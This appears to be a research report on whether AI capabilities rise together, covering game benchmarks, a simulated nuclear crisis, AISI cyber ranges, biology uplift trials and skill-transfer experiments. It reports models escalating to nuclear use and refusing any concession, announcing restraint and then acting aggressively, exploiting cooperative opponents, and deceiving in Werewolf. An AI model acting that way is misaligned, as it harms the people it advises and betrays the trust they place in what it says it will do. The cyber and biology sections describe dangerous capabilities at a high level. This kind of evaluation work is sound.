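Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) tested 17 models at tables of ten, over 20,000 hands. GPT-5.2, which had one of the highest ECI scores at the time, came first. But GPT-5.1 finished seven places below GPT-5, despite almost identical ECI scores (149.8 and 150.0). DeepSeek V3.2, with a score of 146.6, also beat many commercial models. Vals AI warns that short poker games are extremely noisy, and reports that the winner in one seating arrangement went out early in another. These exceptions are therefore weaker evidence than the gap between o3 and Grok 4 at chess.

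A more important gap in the poker evidence is that the program in the study by Provost and colleagues doesn't look for weaknesses in the other player. It follows a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like this means that no opponent can beat it on average. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. The language models had similar patterns. In one common situation, GPT-5.3, the model with the smallest losses, re-raised only with its best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. A rival government would presumably study an AI negotiator for such habits.

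### Winning and cooperating

In chess and two-player poker, one side's gain is always the other's loss, but in many dealings between countries, both sides can gain or both can lose. Counting wins in those cases can reward the wrong behaviour.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over ten rounds, a player who always defects would score 14 points against 9 for a player who cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two players who copy each other this way would cooperate throughout and earn 30 points each, but neither would win. A tournament that counts victories would rank the defector first, while a government looking for a treaty partner would prefer the copier.

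Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models play repeated versions of this game in 2025. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative even when hostile opponents took advantage of them. Claude was more flexible. A capability index doesn't measure these differences in disposition, or what a model tends to do with its abilities.

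Some games reward skills that are useful for both honest and dishonest purposes, such as those a diplomat could use to spot a false promise or make one. In Werewolf, which Game Arena added in 2026, villagers try to identify hidden werewolves through discussion, and the werewolves lie to avoid detection. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also led this ranking. Kelly presents the game as a test of communication, negotiation, and a model's ability to deceive and to detect manipulation.

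### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne tested disposition more directly by having three models act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and announced what it intended to do. Both sides then chose their actions secretly and at the same time, and they did not have to do what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear strike. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident.

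There were 21 games, including one for each model against itself. Nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had an explicit deadline in the scenario. The table shows the results of the games between different models, and how often each model used tactical nuclear weapons.

| Model | ECI | Open-ended wins | Deadline wins | All wins | Games with tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
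| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.7 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 | 86% |

Claude Sonnet 4 won the most games despite having by far the lowest ECI, close to that of OpenAI's o1, which came out a year before GPT-5.2. This is the opposite of what we would expect from general capability, but the sample is tiny. If every game were a coin toss, a given model would win at least eight of its twelve games about 19% of the time.

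In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. It predicted their moves almost as accurately as Claude did, although it tended to underestimate their aggression. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest escalation in each game rose from 175 to 900, and it won most of those games.

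GPT-5.2 had the same general capability in games with and without deadlines, so capability can't explain why it behaved differently. The deadline is a plausible explanation, but Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. If the deadline was responsible, a government that tested a model only in open-ended exercises could badly misjudge how the model would behave in an urgent crisis.

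No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice.

These results are alarming if the models would behave the same way when advising real governments. But the game encouraged aggression somewhat. Every match produced a winner, and the instructions gave one of the two countries a leader with a high tolerance for risk. A model that treated the exercise as a contest might reasonably have concluded that conceding was pointless. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis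 between the United States and China. Those models were also very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

The distinction between skill and disposition is mildly encouraging for sequencing. Developers may be able to make a model more cooperative without waiting for greater general capability, much as they adjust how readily it refuses requests. But a cooperative disposition is useful only if it lasts under pressure, and GPT-5.2's restraint apparently did not last.

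### What fixed rules leave out

Governments in a crisis often have to decide what winning means, which chess players never have to do. The other country may not even be an opponent, since both governments might fear the same accident.

Diplomats can also invent moves. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because the United States secretly promised to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A model choosing from a list of actions, as in Payne's simulation, has little opportunity to devise such a bargain. Even in a free-form game, the designers would have to decide in advance who can take part, whereas a real government can ask a neutral country to mediate or take the dispute to the United Nations.

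Finally, a game ends and the players start again. In the poker study, both sides got their chips back before every hand, so losing everything in one hand had no effect on the next. But a government that bluffs its way through one crisis faces the same neighbours in the next, and they will remember the bluff.

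## Evaluations of cyber and biological capabilities

Models that do better on general benchmarks also tend to do better on tests of weapons-relevant skills, but cyber and biological skills have developed differently. In spring 2026, the best models' cyber skills were several months ahead of their general progress. Models now outscore human experts on tests of knowledge about dangerous biology, but models from mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in the largest public laboratory trial.

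### The length of cyber tasks that models can complete

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, often before their release. One of its measures is the time horizon, an estimate of how long a cyber task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert would need for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

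In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. A time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

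The two models were also close to the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. There were too few failures to estimate how long a task would have to be before these models became unreliable. The task lengths are approximate because AISI timed people on only some tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

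Until February 2026, cyber skills seem to have improved at about the same pace as related skills. AISI's 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Progress in general capability also sped up then. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using data from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for those tasks.

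### Completing a whole attack

Breaking into a company's network requires many different steps in a row, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the sequence. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. The first, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

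In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports average progress, which makes the improvement look less sudden. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 reached step 28 in its best attempt. Measuring only whether a model finishes can make a fairly steady increase in skill look like a leap.

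A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3. The later version was also the first model to finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. So a single model's cyber skills can improve noticeably during development, without a new release.

Both ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to a network that no one is defending, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks. It can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

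Results on another set of simulated attacks, from the security company Irregular, closely follow general capability. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark (both with an ECI of about 153) completed none of their runs. Claude Opus 4.8 (ECI of about 158) completed 16.6%, and Mythos Preview completed 29.2%. A general factor would produce this order, but with only four models it could easily be a coincidence.

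### Cyber skills compared with the ECI

Time horizons grow by doubling and the ECI grows by a steady number of points, so their growth rates can't be compared directly. It is easier to compare how many months ahead of each trend a model is. For example, if the ECI normally rises by 14 points a year, a model 7 points above the trend is six months ahead.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI. Epoch AI had not published a general ECI score for Mythos Preview, but *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, estimated it at about 160 from public benchmark results. GPT-5.5's official score of 158.7 was almost exactly on trend, since a straight line through the record-setting reasoning models up to March 2026 predicts about 159 for its release date.

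| Model | Months ahead of the general trend | Months ahead of the cyber trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 1 (−1 to 3.7) | about 7 (3 to 13) |
| GPT-5.5 | about 0 | about 3 (1 to 5) |

Both models were further ahead in cyber skills than in general capability. The ranges for Mythos Preview barely overlap, so the difference is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

Mythos Preview's lead in cyber skills may also be somewhat exaggerated. Epoch AI examined those skills because they had already attracted a lot of attention. Most models are ahead of trend at something, so an analyst who looks only at a model's best-known skill will tend to find a large lead.

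*How good is Mythos?* came to a different conclusion about cyber skills, putting Mythos Preview less than a month ahead and GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. But it was written before AISI published results for the later version of Mythos Preview, and several of the benchmarks available at the time were too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore more reliable.

Epoch AI's cyber trend covers several companies, so it is fairer to compare it with a general capability trend that does the same. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of the trend in general capability, which would make its cyber lead unremarkable, but that trend includes only Anthropic's earlier models.

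A gap of three to six months is about as large as the head start that Forethought hopes to give helpful tools. It suggests that one kind of skill can move ahead of general capability by a useful amount, although the skill that did so here was a dangerous one.

The gap could come from practice on cyber tasks or from better programming, since someone who attacks software has to understand code. Mythos Preview was also about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, although the model may have memorised some of the answers. If better programming explains the gap, a developer could hardly hold back cyber skills without also holding back programming, which is one of the abilities customers pay for most.

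### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker needs to find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. A defender who finds the weakness can repair it, and may never need a working exploit. It therefore matters a good deal whether skill at finding weaknesses or skill at writing exploits improves first.

Epoch AI's cyber index mostly measures exploits, and Mythos Preview was clearly much better at these than earlier models. The evidence that it is better at finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one major organisations using Mythos Preview to secure their software reported serious flaws in May 2026 at more than three times their 2025 rate. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for this purpose, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

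The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, which was minor, and raised four false alarms. This is a single case, but it fits Epoch AI's view that models were good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them.

If so, AI was more useful to defenders than to attackers for some time, though nobody seems to have planned this. The advantage may be small, because a model that can write an exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real, which saves defenders a lot of work.

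### A harder range in December 2026

AISI has since built harder ranges, including one called "Zero Energy". It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and, unlike that range, was not deliberately built with a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, with an ECI of about 161, never solved it.

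GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 per success, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it was able to finish, at a median cost of $429 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Mathur also reports that, because of a mistake in the set-up, the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. As before, there were no human defenders, and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off.

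AISI nevertheless calls the results a lower bound on what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI describing progress since April as "striking", with no sign of a slowdown. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range, which took five months to build, in just over five hours.

The results are weaker evidence about the general factor. AISI tested three models from one company, and the newer ones did better, as they probably would on most difficult tests. A pass-or-fail result on a cyber range also can't show how many months ahead of trend a model is. Cyber skills have clearly continued to improve, but their lead over general capability may not have grown.

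### Knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry

WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-relevant knowledge, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the September 2026 version of the ECI with four abilities, the best model scores 87.5% on the biology questions, compared with 60.5% for human experts. On the chemistry questions, the scores are 80.9% and 43.3%.

Hazardous knowledge of this kind has increased with general capability for years. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated a general capability score for each model from common benchmarks and compared it with results on safety tests. It found that more capable models also knew much more of the hazardous material in WMDP. The title refers to presenting general progress as progress in safety, but on WMDP general progress makes a model look more dangerous.

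The models in that study are now old, but the pattern probably still holds for any model whose developer has not removed hazardous material from its training data. Because the pattern depends on whether developers remove that material, it is fairly weak evidence that hazardous capabilities are inseparable from general ones.

Multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, and a person can recall a lot of biology without being good at laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work because its questions are about solving problems that arise during experiments. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. Neither kind of test covers biological design tools, which are specialised programs rather than general models.

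### A trial with 153 beginners

In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site tested whether models could help people do laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the safety filters switched off, and the other had only the internet. Both groups had eight weeks to complete a series of tasks modelled on recovering a virus from genetic material.

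Hong and colleagues reported in 2026 that 4 of the 77 people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the group without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model runs from a success rate 9 percentage points lower to one 6 points higher. An increase of 6 points would have almost doubled the success rate.

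*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a result that gives Active Site some confidence that there was no large effect. It also reports signs of modest help on individual tasks, some of which the group with models finished earlier or in fewer attempts.

### Why good test scores did not help the beginners

Models that do well on written tests may still be of little help in the laboratory. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. If this is the main obstacle, test scores could keep rising for years without making much difference to laboratory work.

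The trial's data first seemed to support this explanation. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do at a computer, and then do the work by hand. Of the 60 people in the group with models who requested materials, 56 appeared to have requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a method and a combination of materials that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

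So the models' written advice was part of the problem, even though models of the same generation outscored virologists on written tests. Part of the reason may be that experts write the test questions and include the important details, which a beginner may leave out because they don't know which ones matter. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor questions much worse than 2026 models do, and made several serious mistakes that the newer models don't make.

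Better advice would have helped some people, but most would still have failed. If all 60 had made workable choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work.

The chance of failure also grows with the number of tasks. Suppose a beginner has an independent 40% chance of succeeding at each of three tasks. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If help from a model made success at one task certain, this would rise only to 16%. A large improvement in one part of the work can therefore be hard to detect in the final result.

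A model can attack a computer network itself, so better abilities lead directly to better results. In biology, it still needs a person to do the physical work. This may be why cyber and biological skills look so different in these evaluations, even if both depend on general capability.

### Other evidence about laboratory work

AISI's findings are more worrying than the trial's. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus when they had AI models as when they had only the internet. This is compatible with the trial, because writing a workable plan is only the first part of recovering a virus. But AISI's internal studies also found that beginners can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

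Tests on computers also show larger benefits than the trial did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with models did better than beginners with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review, points out that their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. The relative improvement is large, but the beginners still got most answers wrong.

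More recent models also have weaknesses in planning experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five of them the records of real drug and genetics research up to a particular decision and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria, while Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18%. The models often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it unprompted, since a one-sentence hint could lead them to the right answer.

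The benchmark is small, with 20 tasks and one attempt at each, and it comes from a company, Gamow Labs. It also scores models against what the laboratory decided, so a different but equally sensible choice could lose marks. Still, its results suggest that judgement about experiments has lagged behind knowledge of biology, even in models much more capable than those in the 2025 trial.

These results give some reason to expect dangerous laboratory skills to arrive later than written tests suggest, but it is hard to estimate how much later from a trial of mid-2025 models. The mistakes Rodriguez and colleagues identified were errors of knowledge and reasoning, which general progress tends to correct, so a new trial might well find a larger benefit.

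## Training one skill and measuring the others

An experiment can show whether training one skill raises others, which a comparison of finished models can't do. Researchers train a copy of a model on one skill, then test both the copy and the original on several others. Both started with the same weights, so any reliable difference between them comes from the extra training.

### The transfer ratio

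A simple measure of how far the benefit spreads is:

transfer ratio = gain on the untrained skill ÷ gain on the trained skill

A ratio of 1 means that both skills improved by the same number of points, and a ratio of 0 means that the untrained skill didn't improve. A negative ratio means that the untrained skill got worse. Ratios near 1 for most pairs of skills would suggest a deep world, and ratios near 0 would suggest a contingent one.

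In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had only been pretrained. They used about 47,000 maths problems and nothing else. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and another by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. The table gives average scores on four maths benchmarks, four tests of other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine) and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

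| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |

Before rounding, reinforcement learning raised the maths average by 26.2 points and the other reasoning average by 20.8, so the transfer ratio is 20.8 ÷ 26.2, or 0.80. For the tests that need little reasoning, it is 7.6 ÷ 26.2, or 0.29. (The paper prints an average of 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

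Most of the 0.80 comes from one planning benchmark, ACPBench, on which the score jumped from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that benchmark, the ratio is 0.36, which is less of a problem for sequencing. The jump probably had little to do with maths. Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy on shorter solutions, which improved its maths by less than 5 points, and its ACPBench score still rose to 69.3. The original model may not have known how to answer that kind of question. The ratio can also mislead when the trained skill improves only slightly, as with that copy, for which it is about 3.

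Graduate-level science is a more worrying case. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42.6 to 57.7 after reinforcement learning on maths alone. Maths problems contain hardly any chemistry or biology, so the model presumably got better at using what it already knew. In the four-ability version of the ECI, questions about chemical and biological weapons fall under the same ability as graduate science, so maths training might raise scores on those questions too.

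Supervised fine-tuning had a ratio of 0.69 for other reasoning and −1.11 for the tests that need little reasoning, which means the model lost more points on those tests than it gained in maths. The losses were in abilities such as following instructions, which a forecasting system also needs. This makes the method less attractive to supporters of sequencing, who might otherwise welcome a way to improve one skill while weakening others.

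Huan and colleagues think the difference arises because reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. When they asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning made 14 word choices that the original model would have ranked differently, while a fine-tuned copy made 158. They also compared more than 20 existing reasoning models. Most of those that did well at maths had not carried their gains over to other subjects, but the gains transferred more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

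### Which subjects share gains

A study that trains models only on maths can't show whether training on other subjects has equally broad benefits. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six subjects, using 3,000 training examples from each. The subjects were maths, programming, science, logic puzzles, "simulation" (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. The researchers trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 13 tasks.

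The models improved in maths, programming and science after training on almost any of the subjects. They improved much less in logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on those subjects directly. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the first three subjects are common in pretraining data, so the models already have the knowledge and any reasoning practice helps bring it out. Training on other subjects also helped less on harder tests, even within maths and programming.

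If they are right, cyber skills may be among the most likely to rise with unrelated training, because these skills depend on code, which is plentiful in pretraining data. That would also be a reason to remove dangerous material before pretraining begins.

The choice of training data can still change which of two skills is ahead. Cheng and colleagues' model, trained on all six subjects, scored 34.9% on AIME, a maths competition, and 45.2% on zebra puzzles, which require combining many clues to fill in a grid. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an existing model that started from the same 32-billion-parameter base but was trained mainly on maths, scored 47.5% on AIME and 0.5% on the puzzles. A score as low as 0.5% may partly reflect an unfamiliar answer format, but the two models clearly have different strengths.

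The difficulty of the training examples also affects transfer. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on harder maths problems instead of problems of mixed difficulty, it scored 5.9 points higher on AIME and 9.2 points lower on the programming benchmark HumanEval. A developer who wanted to limit transfer could therefore adjust the difficulty of the examples as well as their subject.

Later studies also find that transfer is lopsided, though they disagree about maths. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers. This improved their maths and programming almost as much as training on maths did. Training with a program that only checked whether answers were correct did less for open-ended chat.

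*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by contrast, found that training on maths improved every other subject, but maths was the hardest subject to improve by training on others. Training on database queries made maths slightly worse. This study calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies, which are more conservative than test scores, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

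There is also a reason to distrust large gains in maths. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models, particularly Qwen models, got better at maths even when the rewards were random or wrong. Random rewards can't teach maths, so when a Qwen model improves at maths after training on something else, the training may only have brought out abilities the model already had.

### Agents and games

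The results are also mixed for agents trained in simulated environments. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time. The models improved by an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively, in environments they had not seen. But after the larger model was trained to follow instructions in a simple grid world, its score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also found in preliminary experiments that performance in unseen environments fell as training continued.

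*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found more transfer among eight kinds of work on a computer's command line. Agents trained only on debugging and system administration also got better at other kinds, such as data processing and numerical work. Security is one of the eight, and an agent that learns to investigate a faulty system may well pick up habits that also help it attack systems.

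Skill seems to transfer less between games. In *Gym-V* (2026), which used visual tasks, training a model on one multi-turn game usually did little to improve its play at the others and sometimes made it worse. This is a little surprising, given how closely poker results followed the ECI. Models may get better at poker because of broad improvements in training rather than practice at other games.

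Researchers are also learning to predict transfer. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) estimates during training how much practice in one subject will help with the others, by comparing the changes each subject would make to the weights. The method then favours the subjects that help most. Someone trying to keep gains narrow could presumably use the same estimate to avoid those subjects.

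### Models trained to bargain

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between small trained negotiators and larger general models. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to sell under contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as price and servicing. Some terms only divided the value, while others let both sides gain by trading concessions. The reward was the seller's result, scaled from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, or −0.3 if the two sides failed to agree. Each model then negotiated 1,152 times against two leading models it had not faced in training.

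| Seller | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 2.3 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4, 4.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | – |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.50 | – |

The 12-billion-parameter model beat both leading models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, but it already matched them before training. The 4.5-billion-parameter model is better evidence for targeted training, because it started well behind them and finished at about the same level. It is also small enough to run on a single graphics card.

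The evidence that the models learned to bargain in general is weaker. One of the nine markets in the test, used-car sales, did not appear in training, and only two of the eight trained versions improved on it by more than chance could explain. A version of the 12-billion-parameter model trained with smaller adjustments to its weights gained 0.032 on car sales and 0.063 overall. A version of the smallest model trained with much larger adjustments did far better against the OpenAI buyer than against the Anthropic one, probably because it had practised only against OpenAI models. A government that trained a negotiator against one kind of opponent might get a poor result against another.

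*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained to negotiate captured more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. The model still performed well against opponents it had not met in training.

But capturing surplus mostly means claiming value, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) found that this can conflict with reaching agreement. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters to trade a single item when neither side knows the other's limit. Supervised fine-tuning on example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share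 of the surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

A reward can also include more than profit. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people which of two negotiations went better for the buyer and fitted a formula to their answers:

score = 1.01 × buyer's share of the surplus + 0.88 × price reduction won + 1.10 × match with what the buyer wanted

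Suppose a buyer would pay $500 for a camera that cost the seller $300. The seller asks for $550 and they agree on $400. The buyer gets half of the $200 surplus (0.5), and the price falls by $150 out of a possible $250 (0.6). If the camera is exactly the one the buyer wanted (1), the score is about 2.1. This formula predicted people's preferences better than profit alone, and models negotiated better when they received feedback based on it, in their prompts or through fine-tuning.

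That is useful for an AI negotiator that has to learn what its side wants, but the formula doesn't include how well the seller does. None of these rewards is given directly for finding an agreement that is good for both sides, which is the skill MacAskill hopes for.

### Models trained to forecast

Developers can train a model to forecast without waiting for new events by using questions about events that happened after its pretraining data ends. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way and reported that it matched or beat the accuracy of leading models at the time. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast did better on 293 Metaculus questions than a 235-billion-parameter model without that training.

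The forecasting company Mantic started with a stronger model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, and trained it on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date, with a reward based on the Brier score. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic's March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, reports that the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8 on a Metaculus scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. It started below every leading general model in the comparison and finished marginally above Gemini 3 Pro.

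The test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions cover events up to December of that year. Mantic says the model had not seen the test questions, but training on later events could still have taught it something about the outcomes of the earlier ones and so helped it on the test.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, avoided this problem by testing only on questions that resolved after all the training questions. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, letting it search for evidence but hiding the market price. On 265 new questions, the model's average Brier score was 0.254. Claude Opus 4.5, which by then was no longer Anthropic's best model, scored 0.256 with the same tools and cost about twenty times as much to run.

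Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so by that measure neither model was useful on these questions, although Afifi and colleagues describe the result as beating the frontier. The questions were deliberately difficult because they left out events the market considered almost certain, but the market still scored about 0.19. The training did make the model's confidence more accurate, reducing its average calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128.

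Small models trained to forecast have matched larger general models several times, usually by a narrow margin or on a single test. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that one such result "suggests, but does not establish" that a better reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

### Side effects on other skills

The most important measurement for sequencing is how training on forecasting or bargaining changes a model's dangerous skills. Mantic and Afifi et al. report only forecasting results, and Tabacof and Joglekar measure only how their models negotiate. With fairly little effort, they could have tested their models on WMDP and a cyber benchmark before and after training.

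Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) did look at other skills in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, usually a name or a place, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. The questions had to be selected carefully because some of the raw ones gave away their own answers. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, reports that training directly on the raw questions made models worse. According to an earlier abstract of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the trained model matched gpt-oss-120b at forecasting.

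*OpenForecaster* reports that the training also improved the model's calibration on three benchmarks unrelated to forecasting, including GPQA. This is real transfer, but it is fairly harmless, because a model can become better calibrated on chemistry questions without gaining any knowledge of chemistry.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reasoning training, which rewards a model only for right answers, can make it overconfident in other subjects, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. Adding a Brier score to the reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Developers could therefore improve calibration by changing what they reward, without waiting for a more capable model.

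### From small open models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used open models with no more than 35 billion parameters, and transfer may work differently in the largest commercial models. Many also began with base models that had only been pretrained. The first round of further training teaches such a model to answer questions properly, which raises many scores at once. Leading commercial models have already had that training, so further training might have narrower effects. But a more capable model may be better at applying what it learns in one subject to another.

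The evidence on size is limited but mildly encouraging for targeted training. In the Gemma experiment, the three larger models gained 0.089, 0.076 and 0.080, in order of size, so the benefit did not clearly shrink as models grew. But Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the smaller models have a different design. Mantic's results show that training can still help at 120 billion parameters, but not that the same training would put an already leading model far ahead of its rivals, which is closer to what sequencing requires.

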